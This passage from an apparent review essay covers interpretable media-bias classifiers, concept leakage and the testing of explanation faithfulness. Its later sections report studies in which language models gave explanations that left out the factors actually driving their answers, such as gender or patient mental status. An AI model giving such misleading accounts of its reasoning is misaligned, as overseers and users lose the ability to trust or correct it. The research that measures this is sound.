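The classifier reached an average macro F1 of 0.69 on five datasets and beat the most recently published result on four of them. Adjectives are easy for people to understand, and a fixed list avoids the near-duplicates that fill IndiVec's database. Adjectives would suit lexical bias, which is mostly a matter of tone, but would be less useful for informational bias, since no adjective describes which fact an article left out.

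Adding an ordinary text embedding to the adjective scores raised performance by 1.8 percent, so the adjectives miss some information about the labels. But the combined model gives a less complete explanation, because its decisions depend partly on embedding values that have no names.

### Concepts found in the data

Experts and language models tend to propose concepts they already associate with a label. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, instead look for patterns in the texts before naming them. Their method, HypotheSAEs, first trains a sparse autoencoder, without using the labels. This small neural network learns to closely reconstruct each text's embedding from a few features in a large set, and each feature often corresponds to one recognisable idea.

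A regression then selects the features that best predict the label. For each one, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, and describes the difference. It does this three times. A smaller model checks each description against 200 further texts, and the program keeps the description that best matches the feature.

Movva and colleagues measure how well a feature separates two groups by comparing texts with and without it:

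S = | share of group A among texts with the feature − share of group A among texts without it |

Suppose a feature is active in 30 of 100 Republican speeches and 10 of 100 Democratic ones. Republicans gave 30 of the 40 speeches with the feature (0.75) and 70 of the 160 without it (0.44), so S is 0.31. If the feature were active in 30 speeches from each party, S would be 0.

The description may not match the feature exactly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. The S of the description is at least the S of the feature minus an error term:

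δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts without the feature or without the described concept)

If precision and recall are both 0.9 and the feature and the concept each occur in 20 percent of the speeches, δ is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 and the description has an S of at least 0.19. This guarantee depends on a language model correctly judging which texts fit the description.

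The researchers tested HypotheSAEs on speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress, news headlines and Yelp reviews, with 20 descriptions for each. Of these 60 descriptions, 45 still helped predict the outcome in new texts when considered together with the others, compared with 24 for the best competing method. On the speeches, the descriptions gave an AUC of 0.70, which means the model ranked a random Republican speech as more Republican than a random Democratic one 70% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the competing methods scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The researchers compared only methods for finding concepts, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts instead of an unrestricted classifier.

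Movva and colleagues also compared their results with an established list of 300 partisan phrases. The phrases alone scored 0.61, and adding 33 descriptions from a larger run raised the score to 0.74. The descriptions were easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats but doesn't show whether the speaker approves of them, whereas the matching description is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

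A concept can predict a label without being a reason for it. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give the example that mentioning national parks predicts a politician's party because some states have much more public land than others, but parks are not themselves a partisan subject. They extended HypotheSAEs to compare texts only within groups that a researcher specifies, such as speeches on the same policy area. One version subtracts each group's average from every feature and label, and gives small groups extra weight.

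In a test with planted differences that were rare in the data, this version recovered them with an F1 of 0.605, compared with 0.235 for the unadjusted method. Experts also gave higher usefulness ratings to the concepts it found in congressional speeches and recordings of mathematics lessons. It fails when a difference points in opposite directions in different groups, and Xu and colleagues offer another version for that case.

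Bias researchers could easily apply this to FlipBias, because AllSides already groups its articles by event. If the left, centre and right articles on one event all mentioned national parks equally, subtracting the average would leave no difference in that concept for the regression to use. The remaining concepts would describe differences in how outlets cover the same event, though they could still include an outlet's house style.

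Sparse autoencoders seem better at finding concepts than at measuring them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simpler methods, including plain prompting, detected known concepts more accurately. They argue that the technique is most useful when researchers don't yet know which concepts they need. For media bias, researchers could sensibly use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate concepts and a current language model to score them by answering a question about each text.

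### Concept models in 2026

Recent models take fewer resources to build and rely more directly on concepts to make predictions. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to add concepts until the set is complete enough for the task, without human labels or a large model. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, predict a text's label solely from its similarity to the concepts, for tasks with only a few labelled examples. Their method is close to IndiVec's matching, but it selects concepts partly by how well they distinguish the labels.

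In *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, Wang (2026) had a language model score customer-service conversations from 0 to 4 on about ten concepts, then revise the concepts' definitions after seeing which customer requests the classifier had confused. The final classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.86 on six kinds of request, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that used word counts. The test had only 54 conversations. The word-count baseline also had no language model, so much of the gain may come from the model's general knowledge rather than from the concepts.

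In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small concept layers at several depths of a language model. The classifier learns the concepts during training, and another language model names them afterwards from typical phrases and examples. Its accuracy stayed close to an unrestricted model's for toxic comments, but its macro F1 fell for emotions, especially rare ones.

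To test whether the classifier uses its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues removed those that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with that of removing the same number at random. The targeted removals had a larger effect, so the classifier relies on the selected concepts. But this doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly, and they warn that a convincing name with weak evidence can mislead users.

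Among the text classifiers discussed here, only the Text Bottleneck Model has results on partisan news, and those date from 2023. We don't know how well a concept model that uses a 2026 language model would do on BABE or BASIL.

### How label information leaks into a concept

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the label that isn't part of the concept's stated meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the model's concepts describe. During training, the model may encode signs of spread in the score for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

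The same thing can happen with a bias concept whose scores look accurate. Suppose that half of all sentences contain a loaded word, and that 75 percent of these and 25 percent of the others are biased. A model gives the following scores for "uses a loaded word":

| Loaded word? | Label | Share of sentences | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Biased | 37.5% | 0.9 |
| Yes | Non-biased | 12.5% | 0.8 |
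| No | Biased | 12.5% | 0.2 |
| No | Non-biased | 37.5% | 0.1 |

Every score correctly shows whether a sentence has a loaded word when rounded to 0 or 1, but the exact scores also reveal the label. Someone who knew only whether a sentence had a loaded word could guess its label correctly 75 percent of the time, but a flexible predictor given the exact scores could be right every time. The reader would still see only that the sentence "uses a loaded word".

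Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its score has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does:

I(score; label) > I(true concept; label)

In this example, the true concept provides 0.19 bits of information about the label, and the score provides 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way label. Leakage can also occur between concepts, such as when the score for "uses a loaded word" contains information about one-sided sourcing.

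Training the concept scores and the final predictor together encourages leakage, because the model can improve its label predictions by storing extra information in the scores. Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each score to yes or no. This reduces accuracy somewhat, by 0.3 percentage points on bird photographs and 1.3 on a set of everyday images in Park's tests. Parisini and colleagues also attribute leakage to an incomplete list of concepts, an unsuitable final predictor and too little emphasis on concept accuracy.

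Rounding doesn't help if the concept's wording reveals the label. A Text Bottleneck Model uses rounded scores and doesn't train GPT-4 on the labels, yet the researchers still judged 15 percent of its concepts to be leaky because those concepts performed the task directly. Similarly, "has a political slant" would predict bias very well but wouldn't explain it. Movva and colleagues found a similar fault in a competing method that predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did. One of its most predictive concepts was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating.

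Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, have a language model describe each image and train a classifier on the descriptions alone. They call this design leakage-free by construction. Visual information can reach the classifier only through the text, but in bird classification, a caption that named the species would still contain the label.

### Measuring leakage

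One test is to predict the label from concepts that should be nearly irrelevant to it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the concepts from weakest to strongest by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. They train one classifier on the true value of the weakest concept and another on the model's score for it, then repeat this with the weakest two, the weakest three and so on. If the model's scores predict the label better than the true values do, the scores contain information about the label beyond the concepts themselves.

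Suppose that a model has three concepts and that the classifiers reach these F1 scores:

| Concepts used | True values | Model's scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest one | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Weakest two | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.117. Debole and colleagues divide it by the largest possible average gap, 0.367, which is 1 minus the average of the true-value column. This gives a leakage score of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

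A developer could also test the concept scores by shuffling them at random among the sentences that people say contain a loaded word, and separately among the sentences that people say don't. If the scores recorded only the presence of a loaded word, accuracy would stay the same. In the earlier example, the accuracy of the predictor that was always right would fall to about 63 percent, because sentences would often receive scores from sentences with a different label. Shuffling a concept's scores across all the texts instead measures how much the predictor relies on that concept. A leaky concept would pass that test easily, as it would pass Ranjbar and colleagues' removal test.

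All of these leakage measures require human labels for the concepts as well as the texts. Researchers have such labels for bird photographs, where wing colour is rarely in dispute. Annotators would probably disagree more about one-sided sourcing, so some of the apparent leakage might be annotation error.

Debole and colleagues applied their measures to image classifiers whose concept labels came from other AI models instead of people. These labels could differ considerably from expert ones, and the classifiers often predicted correctly from poor concepts. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Parisini and colleagues found that their own leakage scores predicted models' responses to interventions well, and better than earlier measures did. They also found leakage in concept embedding models, a popular design that represents each concept by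 a list of numbers. The extra numbers improve accuracy by giving the model more room for unstated information.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that developers should not try to remove all leakage. A model without leakage can be accurate only if its concepts contain everything in the input that is relevant to the label, and real lists of concepts rarely do. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to that list will have trouble identifying reptiles. On bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than other models when Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list of concepts.

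He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, he trains the model to predict well even when the true values replace all its concept scores. He points out that a leak-free model with missing concepts can't fully explain the label either. Parisini and colleagues take the stricter view that a model with leakage only appears interpretable, since its user can't see or correct the hidden information.

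The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. Someone sorting bird photographs may accept some unnamed information in exchange for better predictions, as long as corrections work, but a media bias classifier has to give a reason that an editor or reader can dispute. The most readily available unnamed information in FlipBias and ABP is probably the outlet's identity, which improves the test score without showing that an article is biased. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address them.

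A developer could keep the extra accuracy and still show where it comes from by giving the unnamed information its own line in the explanation. For example, this line might add +0.9 to the total for the "tarring" sentence, raising it to +2.4. If a reader rejects the loaded word, the total falls to +0.4 and the sentence is still "biased". The named concepts alone would give −0.5, so the reader can see that the label depends on information the explanation doesn't name. The developer could then run the model on identical agency reports from different outlets, with and without the outlets' names, and check whether the unnamed part changes.

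## Whether the indicators reflect what drives the prediction

IndiVec labels a text by counting votes from matched indicators. The system can display every indicator that votes, so Lin and colleagues offer the matched indicators as explanations of the prediction. Their reasoning holds for the vote count, but it doesn't cover the earlier step in which GPT-3.5 turns the news text into descriptors. Unnamed information could affect the prediction at that step, as it does when it leaks into concept scores, and nobody has tested how large the effect is.

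### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction, and plausible if it agrees with the reason people would give. For example, a classifier might call every sentence about Mexico biased, but highlight "tarring" in the BABE sentence about Trump "tarring" Mexican migrants. This explanation is plausible, since annotators might well choose the same word, but it is unfaithful. Highlighting "Mexico" would be faithful, and a developer would learn much more from it, although most readers would find it absurd.

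An explanation is simulatable if it lets someone predict the system's answers to other inputs. Someone who saw "Mexico" highlighted could guess the label of the next sentence about Mexico, but someone who saw "tarring" highlighted would often guess wrong.

Researchers disagree about how closely simulatability and faithfulness are connected. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use simulatability to test faithfulness because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does with similar inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, are more cautious and point out that an explanation can improve an observer's predictions even if the model made it up afterwards. In the example, "tarring" would help a little if sentences about Mexico happened to contain many loaded words. Conversely,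 a complete printout of a model's calculations would be faithful but would help almost nobody predict what the model does.

### The argument from IndiVec's design

The case for IndiVec's explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system calculates the label from the matched indicators.
2. The user sees those indicators.
3. Therefore, the user sees what produced the label.

In IndiVec, once the descriptors exist, only the matched indicators can affect the result. This makes it a better starting point than asking GPT-3.5 for a label and a reason, because nothing ties GPT-3.5's reason to its label.

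The first premise is true, but the vote counts the indicators' stored labels, not the meaning of their words. The words only determine which indicators match. For one of Lin and colleagues' test cases, an article about a village that wants stricter gun control, GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptor "No specific sources or citations provided", and the nearest indicator in the database had exactly the same words. The direction of that indicator's vote still depends on the label that its source article in FlipBias inherited from its outlet.

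The reader sees a statement about missing sources, but the vote comes from the rating of an unrelated outlet. A fully faithful explanation would be closer to "GPT-3.5's description of this text resembles its descriptions of articles that mostly came from left-leaning outlets". This is a much weaker reason to call a text left-leaning than the indicators seem to give.

Whether the second premise holds depends on which indicators the reader sees. Lin and colleagues' case studies print only the nearest indicator for each descriptor, so for an article with four descriptors the reader would see 4 of the 40 votes. Suppose each descriptor's nearest indicator is labeled left, and of its other nine, three are labeled left and six neutral. Neutral wins 24 votes to 16, but all four printed indicators are labeled left.

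Lin and colleagues designed IndiTag to list the matched indicators with their similarity scores, along with a bar showing the votes for each descriptor. Every descriptor has the same number of votes, so a user can average the bars to get the overall result. In the example, each bar would be 40 percent left and 60 percent neutral.

Usually no single indicator decides the prediction, so even a complete list can't identify one that did. Removing one of the 24 neutral votes wouldn't change the prediction, and left would win only if nine were removed. The particular indicators may not matter much either, since the 500-indicator database did nearly as well on BASIL as the full one, even though its users would mostly see different indicators for the same sentence.

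The conclusion also needs a premise that Lin and colleagues don't state: that each descriptor depends only on the text features it mentions.

### How a verdict can enter through the descriptors

IndiVec's prompt for descriptors asks for signs "to identify the political leaning", so GPT-3.5 may choose a leaning first, for whatever reason, and then write descriptors that fit it. The search would then find indicators with similar wording, and the vote would return the leaning GPT-3.5 had already chosen.

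Suppose two copies of a report on a tax bill differ only in the outlet they name. For the copy that names Fox News, GPT-3.5 writes "Presents tax cuts as good for growth", which matches right-leaning indicators. For the copy that names Reuters, it writes "Reports the expected effects of tax cuts", which matches neutral ones. Both descriptors are true and both votes are counted correctly, but neither explanation mentions the outlet's name, which caused the difference. This is the same kind of leakage found in concept models, except that the extra information passes through the choice of words instead of the decimals of a score.

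The model can also support a verdict by mentioning only what fits it. A user who checks an article's few descriptors against the text can't detect this one-sided selection without reading the rest of the article.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant information changes a model's explanations even when its verdict stays the same. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of one summary. In some runs, the researchers labelled one paraphrase as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. When the labels didn't change the verdict, the explanations still differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

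The distance of 0.78 is hard to accept as it stands. Tapwal and colleagues calculate the distance between two explanations as (1 − cos) / 2, so 0.78 means a cosine similarity of −0.56. The embeddings would have to point in largely opposite directions, which would be extraordinary for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. In the same study, making one summary wordier moved the explanations by only 0.14 to 0.18 under ordinary prompting, which is more believable.

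Their comparison of procedures is more useful for IndiVec. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, models that gave just a verdict and a reason changed their verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases. When models instead had to write notes with quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone, and then rank them, they changed their verdict in 5 to 22 percent of cases.

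IndiVec already works in roughly this order. But the notes in Tapwal and colleagues' procedure had to quote the text and could not include a verdict, while IndiVec's prompt includes a question about the leaning from the start. Removing the leaning from the prompt and requiring a quotation for each descriptor would be an easy improvement.

The table shows what a user can check at each stage.

| Stage | What does the work | What a user can check |
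|---|---|---|
| Text to descriptors | GPT-3.5 | Whether a descriptor is true, but not why GPT-3.5 chose it |
| Descriptors to indicators | Embedding model | The similarity scores, but not what makes two statements similar |
| Indicators to votes | Stored labels | Each label, but not its grounds without the original article |
| Votes to final label | Counting | Everything, if the display includes all the votes |

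Only the counting is fully transparent. Anyone with the database and the embedding model can also repeat the search, but nothing explains why two items get a particular similarity score. GPT-3.5 writes the descriptors in the only step that takes the text itself as input, and that step is as opaque as any other GPT-3.5 answer.

### Four tests that nobody has reported

The IndiVec and IndiTag papers report no test of faithfulness. In the IndiTag paper, Lin and colleagues take accurate labels as evidence that the matched indicators are meaningful, but an accurate classifier can still have unfaithful explanations. In the IndiVec paper, they plot the 50 nearest and 50 farthest indicators for one BABE sentence. The nearest form four clusters, one for each descriptor, and the farthest are scattered. The plot confirms that the search finds similar statements, but it can't show why GPT-3.5 wrote those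 descriptors.

Four experiments would address the question, and none requires access to GPT-3.5's internal calculations.

IndiTag links each descriptor to sentences in the article, so researchers could delete those sentences and run the system again. For comparison, they would also need to delete other sentences of similar length instead, and to rerun the unchanged article, because GPT-3.5 may write different descriptors each time. Suppose that deleting the linked sentences changes the label for 30 of 100 articles, deleting other sentences changes it for 12, and rerunning the unchanged articles changes it for 8. The linked sentences then influence the label more than other sentences do. If the first two figures were equal, the links would be no better than random at identifying influential sentences.

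A test of names would change only the outlet mentioned in an article. Neither the predicted leaning nor the predicted presence of bias should change. If the label did change and no descriptor mentioned the outlet, the explanation would have omitted the cause. Changing a politician's name requires more care, because the same sneer may lean left when aimed at Trump and right when aimed at Biden. The predicted leaning can therefore change for a good reason, but the text is equally biased either way.

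Researchers could also swap the indicators' left and right labels throughout the database. This would reverse every left or right result without changing the displayed words. The biased/non-biased results would not change, since both leanings count as biased. A more informative test would shuffle labels only among indicators with nearly the same meaning. If the wording indicates a leaning, most of these indicators should already share a label, so the shuffle should change few results. If it changes many, the votes depend on which articles the indicators happened to come from.

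The last test would replace each descriptor's ten matches with ten random indicators and their labels. Some results would stay the same by chance, especially if one label is common in the database. If nearly all results stayed the same, the search would add little, and so would an explanation based on its matches.

### Comparing the stated reasons with the causes

Researchers have run similar tests on language models' explanations in other fields. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74 times out of 100 and cited the candidates' ages, skills and traits. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 times out of 100. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

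Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure they call causal concept faithfulness. It requires two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. The causal effect (CE) is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

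D(P ‖ Q) = sum of p × ln(p / q) over the possible answers

For example, suppose a model calls an article biased 80 percent of the time, but 50 percent of the time after an editor removes the outlet's name. Then D is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.22. If removing the name didn't change the percentage, D would be 0.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and changed questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most.

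One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o had these scores:

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
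| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical method pools evidence across questions. Even with this pooling, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so a single question provides only weak evidence.

They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 about medical cases, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The table shows faithfulness with 90 percent intervals.

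| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The explanations contain some information about the causes, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The omissions are more informative than the scores. On the social questions, both GPT models consistently cited people's behaviour and left out their social identity, regardless of which had influenced the answer. For the bake sale, they almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the situation. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The situation was just as ambiguous, so ambiguity alone can't explain the original answer.

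In one medical case, the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the vital signs, which had a small effect (0.07).

A model that infers an article's leaning from its outlet or the politicians in it could similarly describe only the tone. Researchers could measure this in IndiVec by treating the outlet, party, loaded words and sources as concepts and counting how often the descriptors mention each one. They would have to check the edited articles by hand, because GPT-4o made occasional errors when Matton and colleagues used it to edit questions. The method also has trouble with concepts that often occur together, such as a politician and a party.

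*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on financial data. Four small open models predicted events such as bankruptcy. The researchers also asked each model whether a given feature, such as a financial ratio, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on the classification. They checked the answers against SHAP values, which estimate a feature's influence by averaging how much the prediction changes when the feature is added to different combinations of the others. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

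AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the connotations of a feature's name, so that "profit" seemed positive whatever its effect in the data. But their prompt was about the effect the feature would have on the task, not its effect on the model's own predictions, so a sensible answer could still disagree with the model's SHAP values.

### Predicting a model's other answers

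Results for newer models are more favourable. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions about health, business and ethics. They collected 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as questions about two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. Five other models received the first question and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second question, once with its explanation and once without.

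The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictors less accurate. All 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points.

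An explanation might help because it is sensible, even if it doesn't reflect how the tested model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The tested model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG across all five model families. The researchers attribute this advantage to privileged self-knowledge.

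The models' own explanations had a small advantage. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 percent with them and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. Across the families, the substitutes achieved 88 to 95 percent of the gain from the models' own explanations. Another model that saw only the question and the answer could therefore provide most of the predictive information. Indicators could likewise help people predict IndiVec's labels by describing what usually makes a text seem biased, even if they had nothing to do with why GPT-3.5 wrote its descriptors.

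All five predictors were wrong after 6 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. Judging whether an article is biased is probably more like the dilemmas, since it also involves contested values and groups that models may treat differently. However, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models' explanations generally conceal social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed, but not if sex, race or age did. The models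 may just have been poor at describing how they weighed the relevant facts. These results are less worrying than the omissions Matton and colleagues found, though the two studies used different questions and models.

All five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which is a gain of 5 percent by Mayne and colleagues' formula. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

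Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question again, and the study can't separate this from the effect of the explanation. But the volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

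The study's results are also a reason for caution about using models in place of people. Explanations raised the accuracy of two model judges by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average, but raised the volunteers' accuracy by only 2 points. Model and human predictions agreed on only about 60 percent of the questions that both answered. A high NSG for IndiVec with model predictors would therefore be little evidence of how well its indicators work for human readers until people had taken the same test.

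### Deleting the sentences a model cites

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied the deletion test to transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. For language models, the explanation was the ten sentences that the model named as most influential. For smaller fine-tuned models such as BERT, it was the ten sentences ranked highest by SHAP. The researchers deleted these sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript with the same model. They also deleted random sentences of similar length.

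The table shows the total change after ten deletions, which is ten times the average change per deletion that Bueno and colleagues report. A positive number means the rating fell.

| Model | How it chose sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |
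| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The table doesn't clearly support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' lists. Qwen's list had the largest effect, but Mistral's did hardly better than chance.

Their conclusion relies more on a second experiment, in which they exchanged the lists. Deleting the sentences that language models had named changed the fine-tuned models' ratings much less than deleting the SHAP sentences did. But a language model's list can be faithful without affecting a different model, because it only has to reflect what influenced that language model. SHAP and the language models also had only one or two sentences in common out of ten on average.

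The models had also learned little about the task. The best fine-tuned model was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the same rating, and the best language model was off by 1.02. Because deleting sentences disrupts a conversation, some of the changes may come from missing context.

The models gave only sentence numbers, so the results don't directly concern written reasons. The results are still relevant to IndiTag, whose links from descriptors to sentences are a similar kind of evidence. Qwen's and Mistral's results also suggest that developers should retest those links whenever they change the underlying model.

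### Expert-marked words and attention heads on BABE

In the closest study in media bias, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on a balanced set of 2,762 BABE sentences. They trained each of the four classifiers twice, once in the standard way and once with an added reward for giving more attention to the words that experts had marked as biased.

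Attention is the mechanism by which these models pass information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that control how much one token draws on the others. Chen and colleagues used three ways of turning the weights into a score for every token:

- the last layer's attention from the summary token, an extra token whose representation the classifier uses to choose the label
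- attention rollout, which combines the weights from all the layers
- gradient × attention, which multiplies each last-layer weight by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output

The plausibility test compared the scores with the experts' marks using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked token has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.47 to 0.58 for the summary token's attention, 0.43 to 0.52 for rollout, and 0.54 to 0.69 for gradient × attention. The results varied widely from sentence to sentence. The task is demanding, since experts marked fewer than two tokens in the average biased sentence of about 31 tokens, but even the best scores would often highlight the wrong words.

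To measure faithfulness, Chen and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads that carries most of the information behind the prediction. They replaced the expert-marked words with a blank token and ran both versions of each sentence through the model. They then restored each head's original output, one head at a time, and recorded how much the predicted probability of bias changed. They took the heads with the largest effects, up to 30, as the circuit.

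The two circuit measures depend on the gap between the average predicted probability of bias for biased sentences and for unbiased ones:

retention = gap with only the circuit restored / gap of the intact model

rescue = gap with only the circuit restored − gap with only the circuit disrupted

For standard BERT base, the intact gap was 0.306. Restoring 30 heads in the blanked sentences gave a gap of 0.173, and disrupting the same heads in the original sentences left a gap of 0.083. Retention is 0.173 / 0.306 = 0.57, and rescue is 0.173 − 0.083 = 0.09. The table gives the 30-head results for all eight classifiers, along with each one's best AUROC.

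| Classifier | Training | Best AUROC | Intact gap | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Standard | 0.58 | 0.306 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| BERT base | Expert words | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| BERT large | Standard | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| BERT large | Expert words | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa base | Standard | 0.69 | 0.126 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa base | Expert words | 0.67 | 0.087 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
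| RoBERTa large | Standard | 0.62 | 0.047 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa large | Expert words | 0.66 | 0.071 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between plausibility and faithfulness. RoBERTa large with expert words was the most accurate classifier and had above-average plausibility, but its circuit recovered almost nothing. Across the eight classifiers, the correlation between AUROC and retention is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few cases.

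The highest retention, 0.92 for standard BERT large, means very little because the intact gap it is measured against was only 0.016. Such a small gap is odd for a classifier with a macro F1 of 0.81. The likely reason is that, for the circuit tests, Chen and colleagues trained a simple separate predictor on each model's internal representation instead of using the classifiers' own final layers. That predictor seems to have separated biased from unbiased sentences poorly, so the circuit results may describe it more than the classifiers.

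The comparison is also uneven because a circuit of thirty heads contains about a fifth of the 144 heads in a base model but only 8 percent of the 384 in a large one. Low retention in RoBERTa large is therefore partly to be expected.

The special training was meant to raise plausibility and show whether faithfulness rose with it. But it lowered the best AUROC for three of the four models, so there was little increase in plausibility to study. More fundamentally, AUROC depends on which words have high scores, while retention depends on whether a few heads account for the prediction. A classifier could rely entirely on the highlighted words and still have low retention because it uses hundreds of heads to process them. Deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the label changed would be a direct test.

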